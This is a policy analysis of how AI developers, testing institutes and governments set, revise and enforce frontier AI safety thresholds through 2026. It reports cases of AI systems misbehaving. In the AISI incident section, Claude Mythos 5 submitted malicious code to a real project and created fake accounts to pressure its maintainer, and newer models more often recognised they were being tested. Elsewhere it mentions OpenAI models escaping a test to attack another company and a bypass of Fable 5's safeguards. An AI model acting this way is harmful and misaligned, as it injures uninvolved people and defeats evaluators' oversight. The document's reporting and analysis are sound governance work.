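Anthropic has revised its policy eight times since 2023. In October 2024 it stopped naming specific tests in advance and instead promised to show that its models were far enough from each threshold. It argued that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one, and that fixed tests might miss new risks or be too strict. It also extended the time allowed between full rounds of testing from three months to six. In its log of these changes, Anthropic (2026) admits that one round finished three days late and that some tests left out basic techniques, such as letting the model make several attempts.

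In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed a security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, such as an employee skilled enough to steal a model. The company argued that the weapons danger came mainly from large numbers of users getting around its safeguards, and that few employees could steal a model. It deployed its first models under that standard that month.

The largest change came in 2026. On 10 February Anthropic announced that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed the threshold for AI research, but that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later it rewrote the whole policy. In earlier versions, Anthropic had committed not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, whatever its rivals did. The new version separates Anthropic's own plans from more demanding recommendations for the whole industry,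 which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" unilaterally.

Anthropic explained that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace. It acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for. The company still promises to delay a highly capable model if it can't make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will also delay if all its close competitors have strong safety measures and it does not match them. But Anthropic judges for itself whether either condition holds, and it concedes in its policy that it will often lack the information to be sure.

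Anthropic then revised its definition of automated AI research in April and again on 8 July. The July revision excluded cases where AI merely made up for a slowdown from other causes, leaving the overall speed unchanged. Anthropic said that the threshold was meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, and that a steady pace would not be a sign of this. The distinction is reasonable, and readers had pointed out real ambiguities in the earlier text. But Anthropic's next risk report assessed its models as of a date just one week after the change, and the company both wrote the definition and decided whether it had reached the threshold.

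*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI, gives a mixed assessment of Anthropic's February rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It welcomes the new public roadmaps and risk reports, though both rely largely on what the company chooses to report. It also argues that honesty about constraints is better than promises a company would not keep. Its main concern is that other companies will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

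OpenAI made a similar allowance for competitors earlier, when it revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. It had previously said that it would not release a model that presented more than a "medium" risk. After the revision, according to Fortune (2025), it would consider releasing even a model with a "critical" risk if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) described the revision as a sharper focus on the most important risks, with stronger requirements for reducing them. Experts were split on the revision, and several praised OpenAI for publishing it voluntarily. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that the company had not yet specified what it would do about a model at the Critical level.

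This gap became more important in July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped from a test and attacked another company over the internet. OpenAI was treating its newest model, GPT-5.6, as High rather than Critical for hacking. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that if the incident did not cross the Critical line, OpenAI needed to say much more about how the threshold worked. Another expert thought the line might require a more serious break-in, such as one that gives an attacker control of an operating system. Even after a real attack, experts could read OpenAI's published definition and disagree about whether it applied. OpenAI said of a later model that it could not rule out Critical hacking abilities.

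Google DeepMind has revised its framework three times since May 2024. The latest version, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), added a new kind of threshold, the Tracked Capability Level. An independent review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, describes this and a stricter security standard as improvements. The review criticises the new governance section as thin and says the framework still relies on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

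These revisions did not all change the rules in the same direction, and their timing does not prove that a company was trying to escape a limit. Some corrected mistakes. If a public agency had fixed Anthropic's 2023 tests in law, it would probably now be enforcing tests that no longer work. The argument for flexibility is much weaker when a company changes what it must do once a model crosses a threshold. Anthropic said it gave up its unconditional promise because rivals might not make the same one, and a limit that bound every developer would remove that problem.

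### What the companies say about who should decide

The Frontier Model Forum, which most of the leading developers support, has called for many parties to discuss risk thresholds, but has not said who would convene the discussion or decide if they disagreed. For now it prefers thresholds based on capabilities, because companies can measure these more easily than risk, but it leaves open how to determine whether a model has crossed one.

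The Forum also describes an approach it attributes to Meta, in which a company lists disastrous outcomes and tests whether its model could "uniquely" enable one of them. The word "uniquely" makes rivals' models the baseline, so a new model may pass because a rival has already released one that could help cause the same disaster. As with OpenAI's rule about competitors, the first careless release could loosen the limit for every company.

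Anthropic goes further than the Forum by accepting that others should eventually judge its safety arguments, though it doesn't back any particular regulator. It says in its policy that the best arrangement is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers, deciding which ones must make a case for safety and whether that case is adequate. It wants countries to harmonise their rules so that companies don't seek out the weakest. Until then, standards organisations and auditors might enforce high standards through voluntary agreements.

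### Anthropic's threshold and METR's review

In 2026, Anthropic was letting METR, an outside organization, examine its risk reports. After reviewing the February report's section on automated research, METR expected Anthropic to amend the public version (METR, 2026). For the August report, METR could also read a private version and other internal data.

The disagreement that followed was about a small difference. In the public report, Anthropic said that AI progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2", the level at which its threshold could apply. METR calculated from the private report that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was therefore true, but METR thought "roughly two" would have told readers more. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes the private report as saying that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor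 of 2 overall", although Anthropic also believed its central estimate was more likely too high than too low.

In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low. But METR found it plausible that the company had crossed its early warning threshold by then. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking it had not.

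METR published a broader study on the same day. Its staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and examined data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises how much the figure depended on the method:

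| Method | Estimated speed-up |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from Anthropic's index of benchmark scores | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other reasonable ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Same calculation with other developers' models included | 1.4 times |

METR suggested two explanations for why the figure was lower when other developers were included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, but stressed that it was very unsure. Reasonable methods give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, so whether a threshold of 2 has been crossed depends largely on the method, and Anthropic currently chooses both the threshold and the method.

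On 9 November Anthropic said in the documentation for its new Claude Mythos 5.2 model that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day it told prospective investors that the company had met the threshold, based on its overall pace and the models it expected to build rather than its current ones. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the first concerns a single model and the second the direction of the company's research. The policy allows the company to act on what it expects as well as what it observes. This is cautious in one respect, because by the time faster progress shows up in benchmarks, the research that caused it is already finished.

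The announcement appeared in an amended share prospectus, and Zinner found no separate notice in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Two weeks earlier the company had warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards, and a week later it added that this had already happened. A company that misleads investors can face legal penalties, which may be why the prospectus was more informative than the documents written for people worried about safety.

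Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. The company plans to log all critical AI development and have AI check the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour. It also plans to test its models' values more systematically and pursue ambitious security research. Its policy requires an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report that covers a model past the threshold. But the November decision was based on models that did not yet exist, so it is unclear which report would be the first to need this review. Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications.

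### The terms for embedded assessors

In October, before these findings, Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to its own staff's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. It therefore wants outsiders to see the evidence and publish their conclusions. It requires evaluators to be experts and to hold no shares in the company they assess. It is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture. Under a voluntary accord with the White House, the company had pledged to use outside evaluators.

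In November, OpenAI announced an arrangement with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms of recent outside checks differ, especially on publication.

| Arrangement | What assessors can see | The company's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's October review of misalignment at Anthropic | The internal risk report | Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but did neither |
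| METR's November study of AI progress at Anthropic | Internal data and interviews with staff | Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that it had |
| METR's embedded team at Anthropic | Much of what an employee can see | No veto, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Whatever falls within an agreed scope | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay |

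Removing Anthropic's veto over publication is a real improvement. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, said that Anthropic had requested only minor changes, but the terms of that review would have let it suppress the whole document. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, stresses that the company can no longer suppress the embedded team's reviews.

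Redactions can still remove most of what a reader would need. METR says in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to keep confidential information from speeding up other developers. That may well be right, since a full account of how AI speeds up research could help rivals do the same. But the missing material included forecasts for future models, and Anthropic based its November decision partly on what it expected from such models, so outsiders cannot check the forecasts behind that decision.

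Others have drawn large conclusions from the unredacted evidence. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that a naive extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without human help, less than a year away. Readers can't tell whether the redacted evidence would make that forecast more or less likely.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too closely tied to Anthropic, too small for the job and dependent on access that the company can withdraw. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. METR also helped develop the idea of company safety policies in 2023, so it is now assessing a system it partly designed. Gyges points out that an accountant with such ties would usually have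 to decline an audit.

METR's conduct in November answers part of this criticism. It accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment, and it published a finding that the company's public report was less informative than it should have been. A captured assessor could easily have excused saying nothing, since 1.97 is less than 2. But METR did this work with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, and Anthropic's cooperation does not oblige other companies to admit outside assessors.

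More access would also help with failures unrelated to thresholds. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on some of its contractors' conversations with its models, 133 million of them according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The company had set a limit, decided that its models might have reached it and built the safeguard, but did not notice for eleven months that part of the safeguard was off. It disclosed the lapse itself in the August report. An embedded assessor might have found the lapse sooner if someone had asked the assessor to look. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of the AI platform Hugging Face, says in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

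If a public agency had this job, officials with the power to delay a release could see the redacted pages. METR saw the evidence that Anthropic later redacted, but it had no authority to make the company act on it. The public still would not see those pages, because an agency would also have to keep some of this evidence secret.

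## The record of public testing bodies

METR saw Anthropic's internal evidence because the company allowed it to. Two government testers, the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI, also rely on voluntary agreements to get models, and neither can stop a release. Their record is good evidence of whether governments can hire people who understand frontier models and test them well, but weaker evidence of how well a government would choose a safety threshold, because neither body has set one that developers must obey.

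| | UK AI Security Institute | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Annual funding | About $80–90 million | $10 million, plus about $5 million from a loan |
| Staff | Probably more than 90 | About 30 |
| Companies that have agreed to give access | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft | The same four and xAI |
| Publication | Publishes methods and findings | Stopped publishing model assessments in June 2026 |

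The British figures are estimates based on comparisons with CAISI. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), CAISI's regular budget is about an eighth of the UK institute's, which implies about $80 million for the UK institute. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* includes the loan in CAISI's budget and puts the UK institute's budget at almost six times CAISI's and its staff at more than three times CAISI's. The figure of 30 for CAISI comes from a CNN story carried by KEYT.

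### The UK AI Security Institute

The British government created the institute in 2023 to give governments first-hand knowledge of how safe frontier models are. It hired people from Google DeepMind and other leading developers, which helped the companies trust it, according to an article for CEPA, a think tank. The article's author is a Google policy fellow, and the institute tests Google's models. The institute has now evaluated more than 30 models.

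GPT-5 is the clearest case of the institute's results changing a product. Before OpenAI released the model in 2025, the institute found more than a dozen vulnerabilities that would have let users develop biological weapons, and CEPA reports that all were fixed before release. The tests improved the safeguards but did not stop the launch. In 2026 the institute was the only body outside the United States to get access to Anthropic's first Mythos model, and within a week it published a warning that the model could hack into critical infrastructure. The warning supported Anthropic's own earlier decision not to release the model generally.

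*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the AI Security Institute's account of its first year, describes the institute's methods. Some of its automated tests give the model tools and a longer job, such as finding a hidden piece of text in a computer system. Experts also probe models by hand. Human uplift studies compare how well people do a harmless substitute for a dangerous task when they use the model and when they use ordinary tools such as internet search. The institute warned against drawing strong conclusions from automated tests alone. A regulator would be doing that if it based a legal limit on a benchmark score without first checking the score against human studies.

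The institute combined these methods in three stages, which it called a work in progress:

1. Automated tests cover many subjects quickly, with a report in one to two weeks.
2. If they suggest a worrying jump in ability, testers spend another one to two weeks on manual work and some expert probing.
3. If the jump is large or the new results are worrying, experts spend several weeks on a full investigation, which can include human studies.

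This saves effort, but a dangerous model that looks ordinary in the first stage never reaches the second. If the first two stages each flagged 90% of the dangerous models tested, only 81% of all dangerous models would reach the third. The institute listed such misses among its open questions.

### Whether the tests can certify a model

In the same account, the institute said the science was "too nascent" for its tests to serve as certification, meaning a confident assurance that a model is safe. Testers could not be sure that they had found everything a model could do. Users might later give the model new tools or extra training, and someone might deliberately make it fail a particular test.

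The institute held that view when it had published results for only four models, so the statement is weak evidence of what it thinks now. In its 2026 guidance for developers, the institute says it does not want to mandate requirements, but the guidance is about its role and leaves open whether the science has matured.

Certifying a model as safe also demands more of a test than finding faults does. The flaws the institute found in GPT-5 were real regardless of what else it had missed, and OpenAI could fix them. But a score below a safety threshold counts as permission to release, even if the test missed a danger. A body that is good at finding faults may therefore still be unable to say when a model is safe enough. The institute had started to identify its own capability thresholds and planned to decide in advance which results would count as crossing them.

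A test is a poor guide to a model's behavior if the model can detect that it is being tested. This was one of the institute's early worries, and it has become more pressing. The institute encountered this problem while investigating an accident of its own.

### The July 2026 test incident

In July 2026 the institute tested the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. During the test, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. Anthropic, in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

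The institute later replayed the scenario and published the results in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. Yet when the institute asked separately, the model often said that such an attack would be harmful, so a tester who relied on such questions would have missed the danger. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so part of the improvement may appear only in tests.

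The accident shows that a public tester has duties to outsiders as well as to the developer and the government. The maintainer had not agreed to take part in an experiment. When a tester switches off a model's safeguards, it becomes responsible for containing the model. It needs to block or closely monitor the model's access to real systems, have someone ready to stop the test, and promptly warn anyone affected. But a model cut off from the internet may behave differently or notice that the setting is artificial. A realistic copy of the internet would be safer than the real one, though harder to build.

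Private testers can be careless too. In the same month, OpenAI's models escaped from one of the company's own tests and did attack another company. But after the British accident, the institute and Anthropic each investigated events in which they had a stake. Both published their findings, which allows others to check them, but an investigator from outside both organisations would be better placed to say whether the tester was at fault.

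### CAISI

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the standards agency inside the Commerce Department. It tests American developers' models under voluntary agreements, evaluates foreign models and is supposed to coordinate other federal agencies on AI risks. No statute sets out these duties. Transformer reports that its technical staff has a reputation as one of the best in Washington. The staff includes Paul Christiano, who used to lead work on aligning models at OpenAI.

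Under the first agreements, Anthropic and OpenAI gave NIST access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements did not provide for public reporting on the tests and did not cover every frontier developer. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed new agreements in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). That month, the Commerce Department removed the details of the new agreements from its website without explanation.

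CAISI's effect on releases is hard to see. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none from CAISI, though CAISI may have reported problems privately. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's models days before the government forced them offline in June, but Transformer concludes that the results had little influence on that decision.

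NIST has at least begun to build its own tests. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the agency launched a service in July that will use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas. If NIST keeps those data from developers, the service could provide the independently owned, held-out tests that FrontierMath and Chatbot Arena lacked.

### What Executive Order 14409 covers

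On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave the central role in testing to the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic intelligence agency. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) sets up a classified process for measuring how good models are at hacking. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, determines which models are above a classified threshold and are therefore "covered frontier models". Commerce has only a consulting role, through NIST's director, and the order does not mention CAISI.

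Developers may then join a voluntary framework. They can ask whether a model is covered and give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". They can also help choose those partners, who get early access to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. Under the order, this section cannot be read as authorising mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

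The threshold determines which models the government looks at. It does not establish what result would make a model too dangerous to release, or what a developer must do about a bad result. Because it covers only hacking, a model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at helping someone make a pathogen would fall outside it.

An earlier draft allowed the government up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm. The first two of the British institute's three stages take two to four weeks when done one after the other, so they would usually fit into 30 days but often not into 14. Adding the third stage, several weeks of deeper work, would usually bring the total to more than 30 days. Hacking is easier to test automatically than biology, and the institute published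 its first Mythos results within a week, so a month may be enough for the order's narrow purpose, though it would be short for a full safety review.

White House spokeswoman Liz Huston, quoted in IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*, defended the order as a "common-sense approach of collaborating with industry to balance innovation and security". The Congressional Research Service sees possible gaps if major developers decline to take part, the government defines covered models narrowly, or the review is too short. It adds that a central store of sensitive details about models would attract spies and criminals.

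### From voluntary access to approval before release

Within weeks the government was deciding who could use new models, though it did so outside the order's framework, which did not yet exist.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 June | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic withdraws both models within about a day |
| 26 June | The government lets Anthropic release Mythos 5 to a limited group, and OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the government's request |
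| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts its restrictions on both Anthropic models |
| 8 July | Axios reports that the administration has cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch |
| 1 August | The framework meets its deadline, but the White House does not publish it |

The government had reason to act against Fable 5, because researchers at Amazon had reportedly found a way around its safeguards that let it do hacking work it was meant to refuse. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, a senior White House official called the export controls "a last resort" and said that officials had first spent hours begging Anthropic to cooperate. Anthropic replied that other models on the market could already do the same things, and more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders agreed in an open letter.

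This was partly a disagreement about the baseline, since Anthropic compared Fable 5 with models already on sale. The government disclosed neither a specific threat nor a threshold, so outsiders could not tell what it was comparing the model with or whether it was right. It lifted the controls after Anthropic privately agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with officials on future models. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American organisations. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes the sequence as flip-flopping.

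OpenAI's case looks more like approval before release, because the government intervened before the launch. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI said officials had asked for a limited preview and that it did not think such a process should become the long-term default. OpenAI wrote only that it had told the government who the first partners were, while Fortune (2026) reported that the government had approved them. OpenAI could perhaps have refused, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic, and it waited for permission before the wider launch.

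The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reaches the same conclusion from a progressive position, though it accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) makes a similar argument from the right. "Licensing" is a fair description of June and early July, but the evidence comes from two companies over about four weeks. Those companies also had no published criteria or way to appeal, which a normal licensing system provides.

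Later practice is hard to judge because the framework is unpublished. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House would not disclose what is in the framework, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that large developers had read it by September, while most open-source developers had not. A company that knows the rules can prepare for them, so the secrecy favors the largest developers even if the rules are fair.

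Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions* that in October it was still unclear whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the UK institute could lose the early access to American models that most of its useful work depends on.

### The Federation of American Scientists' critique

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it. Nobody outside the NSA has both the authority and the expertise to catch a mistake. If the NSA's tests missed an important kind of hacking, for example, the agency could wrongly classify a dangerous model as not covered, and the public would not know there was anything to dispute.

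The federation would bring in federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, to assess the tests. The centres' contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers. They already have secure buildings and suitable staff. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

This would protect the tests from industry influence better than from government pressure. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, pays for much of these centres' work, so a centre might hesitate to tell its main customer that a test was poor. But a second group of experts could still catch honest errors, which may be more common than deliberate ones.

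The federation also complains that the order gives no criteria for choosing trusted partners. It wants NIST to publish some, based on what an organisation does. The choice matters because partners can use a powerful model before their competitors or opponents can. Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, describes a hypothetical administration that gives early access to the Republican National Committee but not to the Democratic National Committee.

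The NSA has good reasons to keep the tests secret. The Atlantic Council would therefore leave some technical details classified but publish the criteria that can lead to a restriction. Developers would not see the networks used in the test, but they would know, for instance, that the government may restrict a model that can break into well-defended networks without help.

### Who controls CAISI

Government money frees a tester from depending on the companies, but officials can then choose its leaders, cut its budget and stop it from publishing. Most of this happened to CAISI in 2026. In April the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Kahn attributes the removal to Burns's past work at Anthropic. Transformer reports that it was attributed partly to the administration's hostility to the company.

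Burns's background did create a possible conflict of interest, because he would have overseen tests of his former employer's models. Agencies can manage such a conflict by keeping the official out of the cases it affects. A general ban on people from frontier developers would exclude many of those best able to do the job, including Christiano and much of the UK institute's early staff. A ban only on people from a company out of favour would be political.

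Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months. Collins (2026), in *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned*, found no stated reason. Kahn reports that some people believed CAISI had lost influence in a struggle between departments over AI policy, but that doesn't establish why Fall left. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head, and CAISI still had no permanent leader in November.

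The administration also stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments in June. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing The Wall Street Journal, says CAISI was expected to continue testing internally. Some officials wanted to move the work to the NSA, while others told CNN that only CAISI had the right staff and that the NSA's secrecy rules would complicate the job. A White House official told CNN that the president's team was "working closely together to balance innovation and security".

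By November, two former officials had told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. Critics fear officials could change or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring CAISI more attention and money. The White House did not answer specific questions about the arrangement, but said Trump had commissioned a report on AI risks from his science advisers and would maintain American leadership.

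Closeness to political leaders alone does not explain the difference between the two bodies. The UK institute's chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI, and its interim director came from British intelligence. But the institute still publishes its findings, so outsiders are more likely to notice if ministers ignore or distort them.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

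The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over military contracts affects how far a company can trust the government with an unreleased model. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions. After talks failed, the Defense Department declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label that the Atlantic Council says is usually reserved for foreign adversaries. Fortune dates the designation to March, while Wilf-Townsend dates it to February.

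In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But in September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026), but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

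The government's argument has some force, since an army that relies on a model has reason to worry if the supplier can change the model's behavior. But most developers can update their models, so the argument alone does not explain why the Pentagon singled out Anthropic.

The Commerce Department kept its testing agreement with Anthropic throughout the dispute, which suggests that technical cooperation can survive a serious political quarrel. But the Atlantic Council warns that companies may stop sharing information with CAISI if their disclosures can lead to enforcement, and it recommends that the threshold for reviewing a model not depend on information its developer volunteers.

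## Arrangements already in force

The Atlantic Council's fear that companies will stop sharing information matters less where the law requires them to share it. The EU and three American states have passed such laws, although New York's doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027. At the federal level, the White House has a voluntary accord with six companies. Developers still set most of their own thresholds under all of these arrangements. The arrangements differ in how much a public body can find out about a threshold and what it can do about a bad one.

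### Which models the EU covers

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties for general-purpose models on those with "systemic risk", which roughly means models that are among the most capable and could do serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting this condition, or of learning that it will. The developer may argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission decides whether it is.

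The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. The criteria include benchmark results, the number of users and the size of the training data.

A fixed amount of computation becomes a worse guide to a model's capabilities as training methods improve. The EU AI Act therefore lets the European Commission change its computation threshold, and add benchmarks and other indicators, through a delegated act, a form of secondary law. A delegated act takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object within three months, or six if they ask for more time. The Commission thus already has legal power to choose benchmarks for frontier AI, but only to decide which models fall under the Act's strict rules. A high score could bring a model under those rules but would not prohibit its sale.

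A scientific panel of up to 60 experts advises the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The Commission selects the members, who must be independent of AI developers. They help develop tests and benchmarks, and they can formally alert the AI Office if they suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. The panel cannot set thresholds or give companies orders.

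### What the Code of Practice leaves to companies

Under the EU AI Act, the developer of a systemic-risk model must evaluate it with up-to-date methods, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The Act sets no maximum test score and no acceptable probability of harm. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, gives more detail. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

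The safety chapter sets out a procedure for each model:

1. The company identifies the systemic risks. It must always consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.
2. It tests the model, builds a risk model and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be.
3. It compares the result with its own acceptance criteria. These usually consist of risk tiers, which must be measurable and based at least partly on the model's abilities. At least one tier must lie above what the model has reached, and the company must allow a safety margin.
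4. If the risk is not acceptable, the company must add safeguards, hold the model back or withdraw it, and then assess the risk again.

The company sends the AI Office its framework and a report on each model, including its reasons for judging the risk acceptable. It must normally also bring in independent evaluators, whom it chooses itself. It can do without them if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the company searched early and found nobody qualified.

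The Code therefore specifies the procedure in much more detail than the acceptable result. One company could set its threshold at a model that helps a trained biologist make a weapon, and another at a model that helps a novice. Both might comply if they justified their choices well. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind can also keep their different definitions of dangerous automated research as long as the AI Office finds each adequate.

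That assessment could give the AI Office more influence than the Code's wording suggests. If the Office kept rejecting tiers above a certain level of danger, companies would learn where the real limit was. The Office would then be setting a threshold through private correspondence, and outsiders would find it hard to check whether every company faced the same one.

The Code is also meant to be temporary. Developers can rely on it until European standards bodies produce a formal standard, and a company that follows the standard will be legally presumed to comply with the duties it covers. Companies send many of the engineers on standards committees, so the industry's influence could grow at that stage without any change in the law.

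### The dispute over who influenced the Code

The Commission appointed 13 independent experts to lead the drafting in four working groups. Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical ways to reduce risk. About 1,000 participants from companies, universities, civil society and governments could comment on three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025. The Commission and the member states then had to judge whether the final version was adequate.

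Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, argued in April 2025 that developers had privileged access. Developers had their own workshops with the chairs, while most other participants had to rely on written comments and very large meetings.

The Commission had announced these workshops at the start and promised to share the minutes with all participants. It also had a legal basis for treating developers differently, since the Act lets the AI Office invite model developers and national authorities to help draw up a code, and gives civil society and academics a supporting role. The chairs did not have to accept companies' requests, and Meta's refusal to sign suggests that they did not accept all of them.

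One change between drafts shows why access matters. The second draft listed large-scale illegal discrimination among the risks every signatory would have to assess. In the third, the chairs moved it to a list of risks that companies could consider. Several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act objected to making such risks optional. A shorter compulsory list suits developers, but the chairs may have thought that discrimination depends mainly on how people use a model, which other parts of the Act address. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, the change favoured the industry, but there is no proof that the industry caused it.

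### Enforcement since August 2026

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026, as The Next Web reported that month, it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

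The Commission's power to evaluate models is especially important for the choice of tests. If a company's information is insufficient, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can demand access to the model and even to source code, and it can appoint outside experts to do the testing. A developer that refuses risks a fine, whereas the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI depend on agreements that a company can end. The Commission could therefore build a held-out test and run it on a model even if the developer did not want to take part, though it would need enough skilled staff to do this well.

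The first big case may not settle how strict the thresholds must be. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked them how they contain and test their models.

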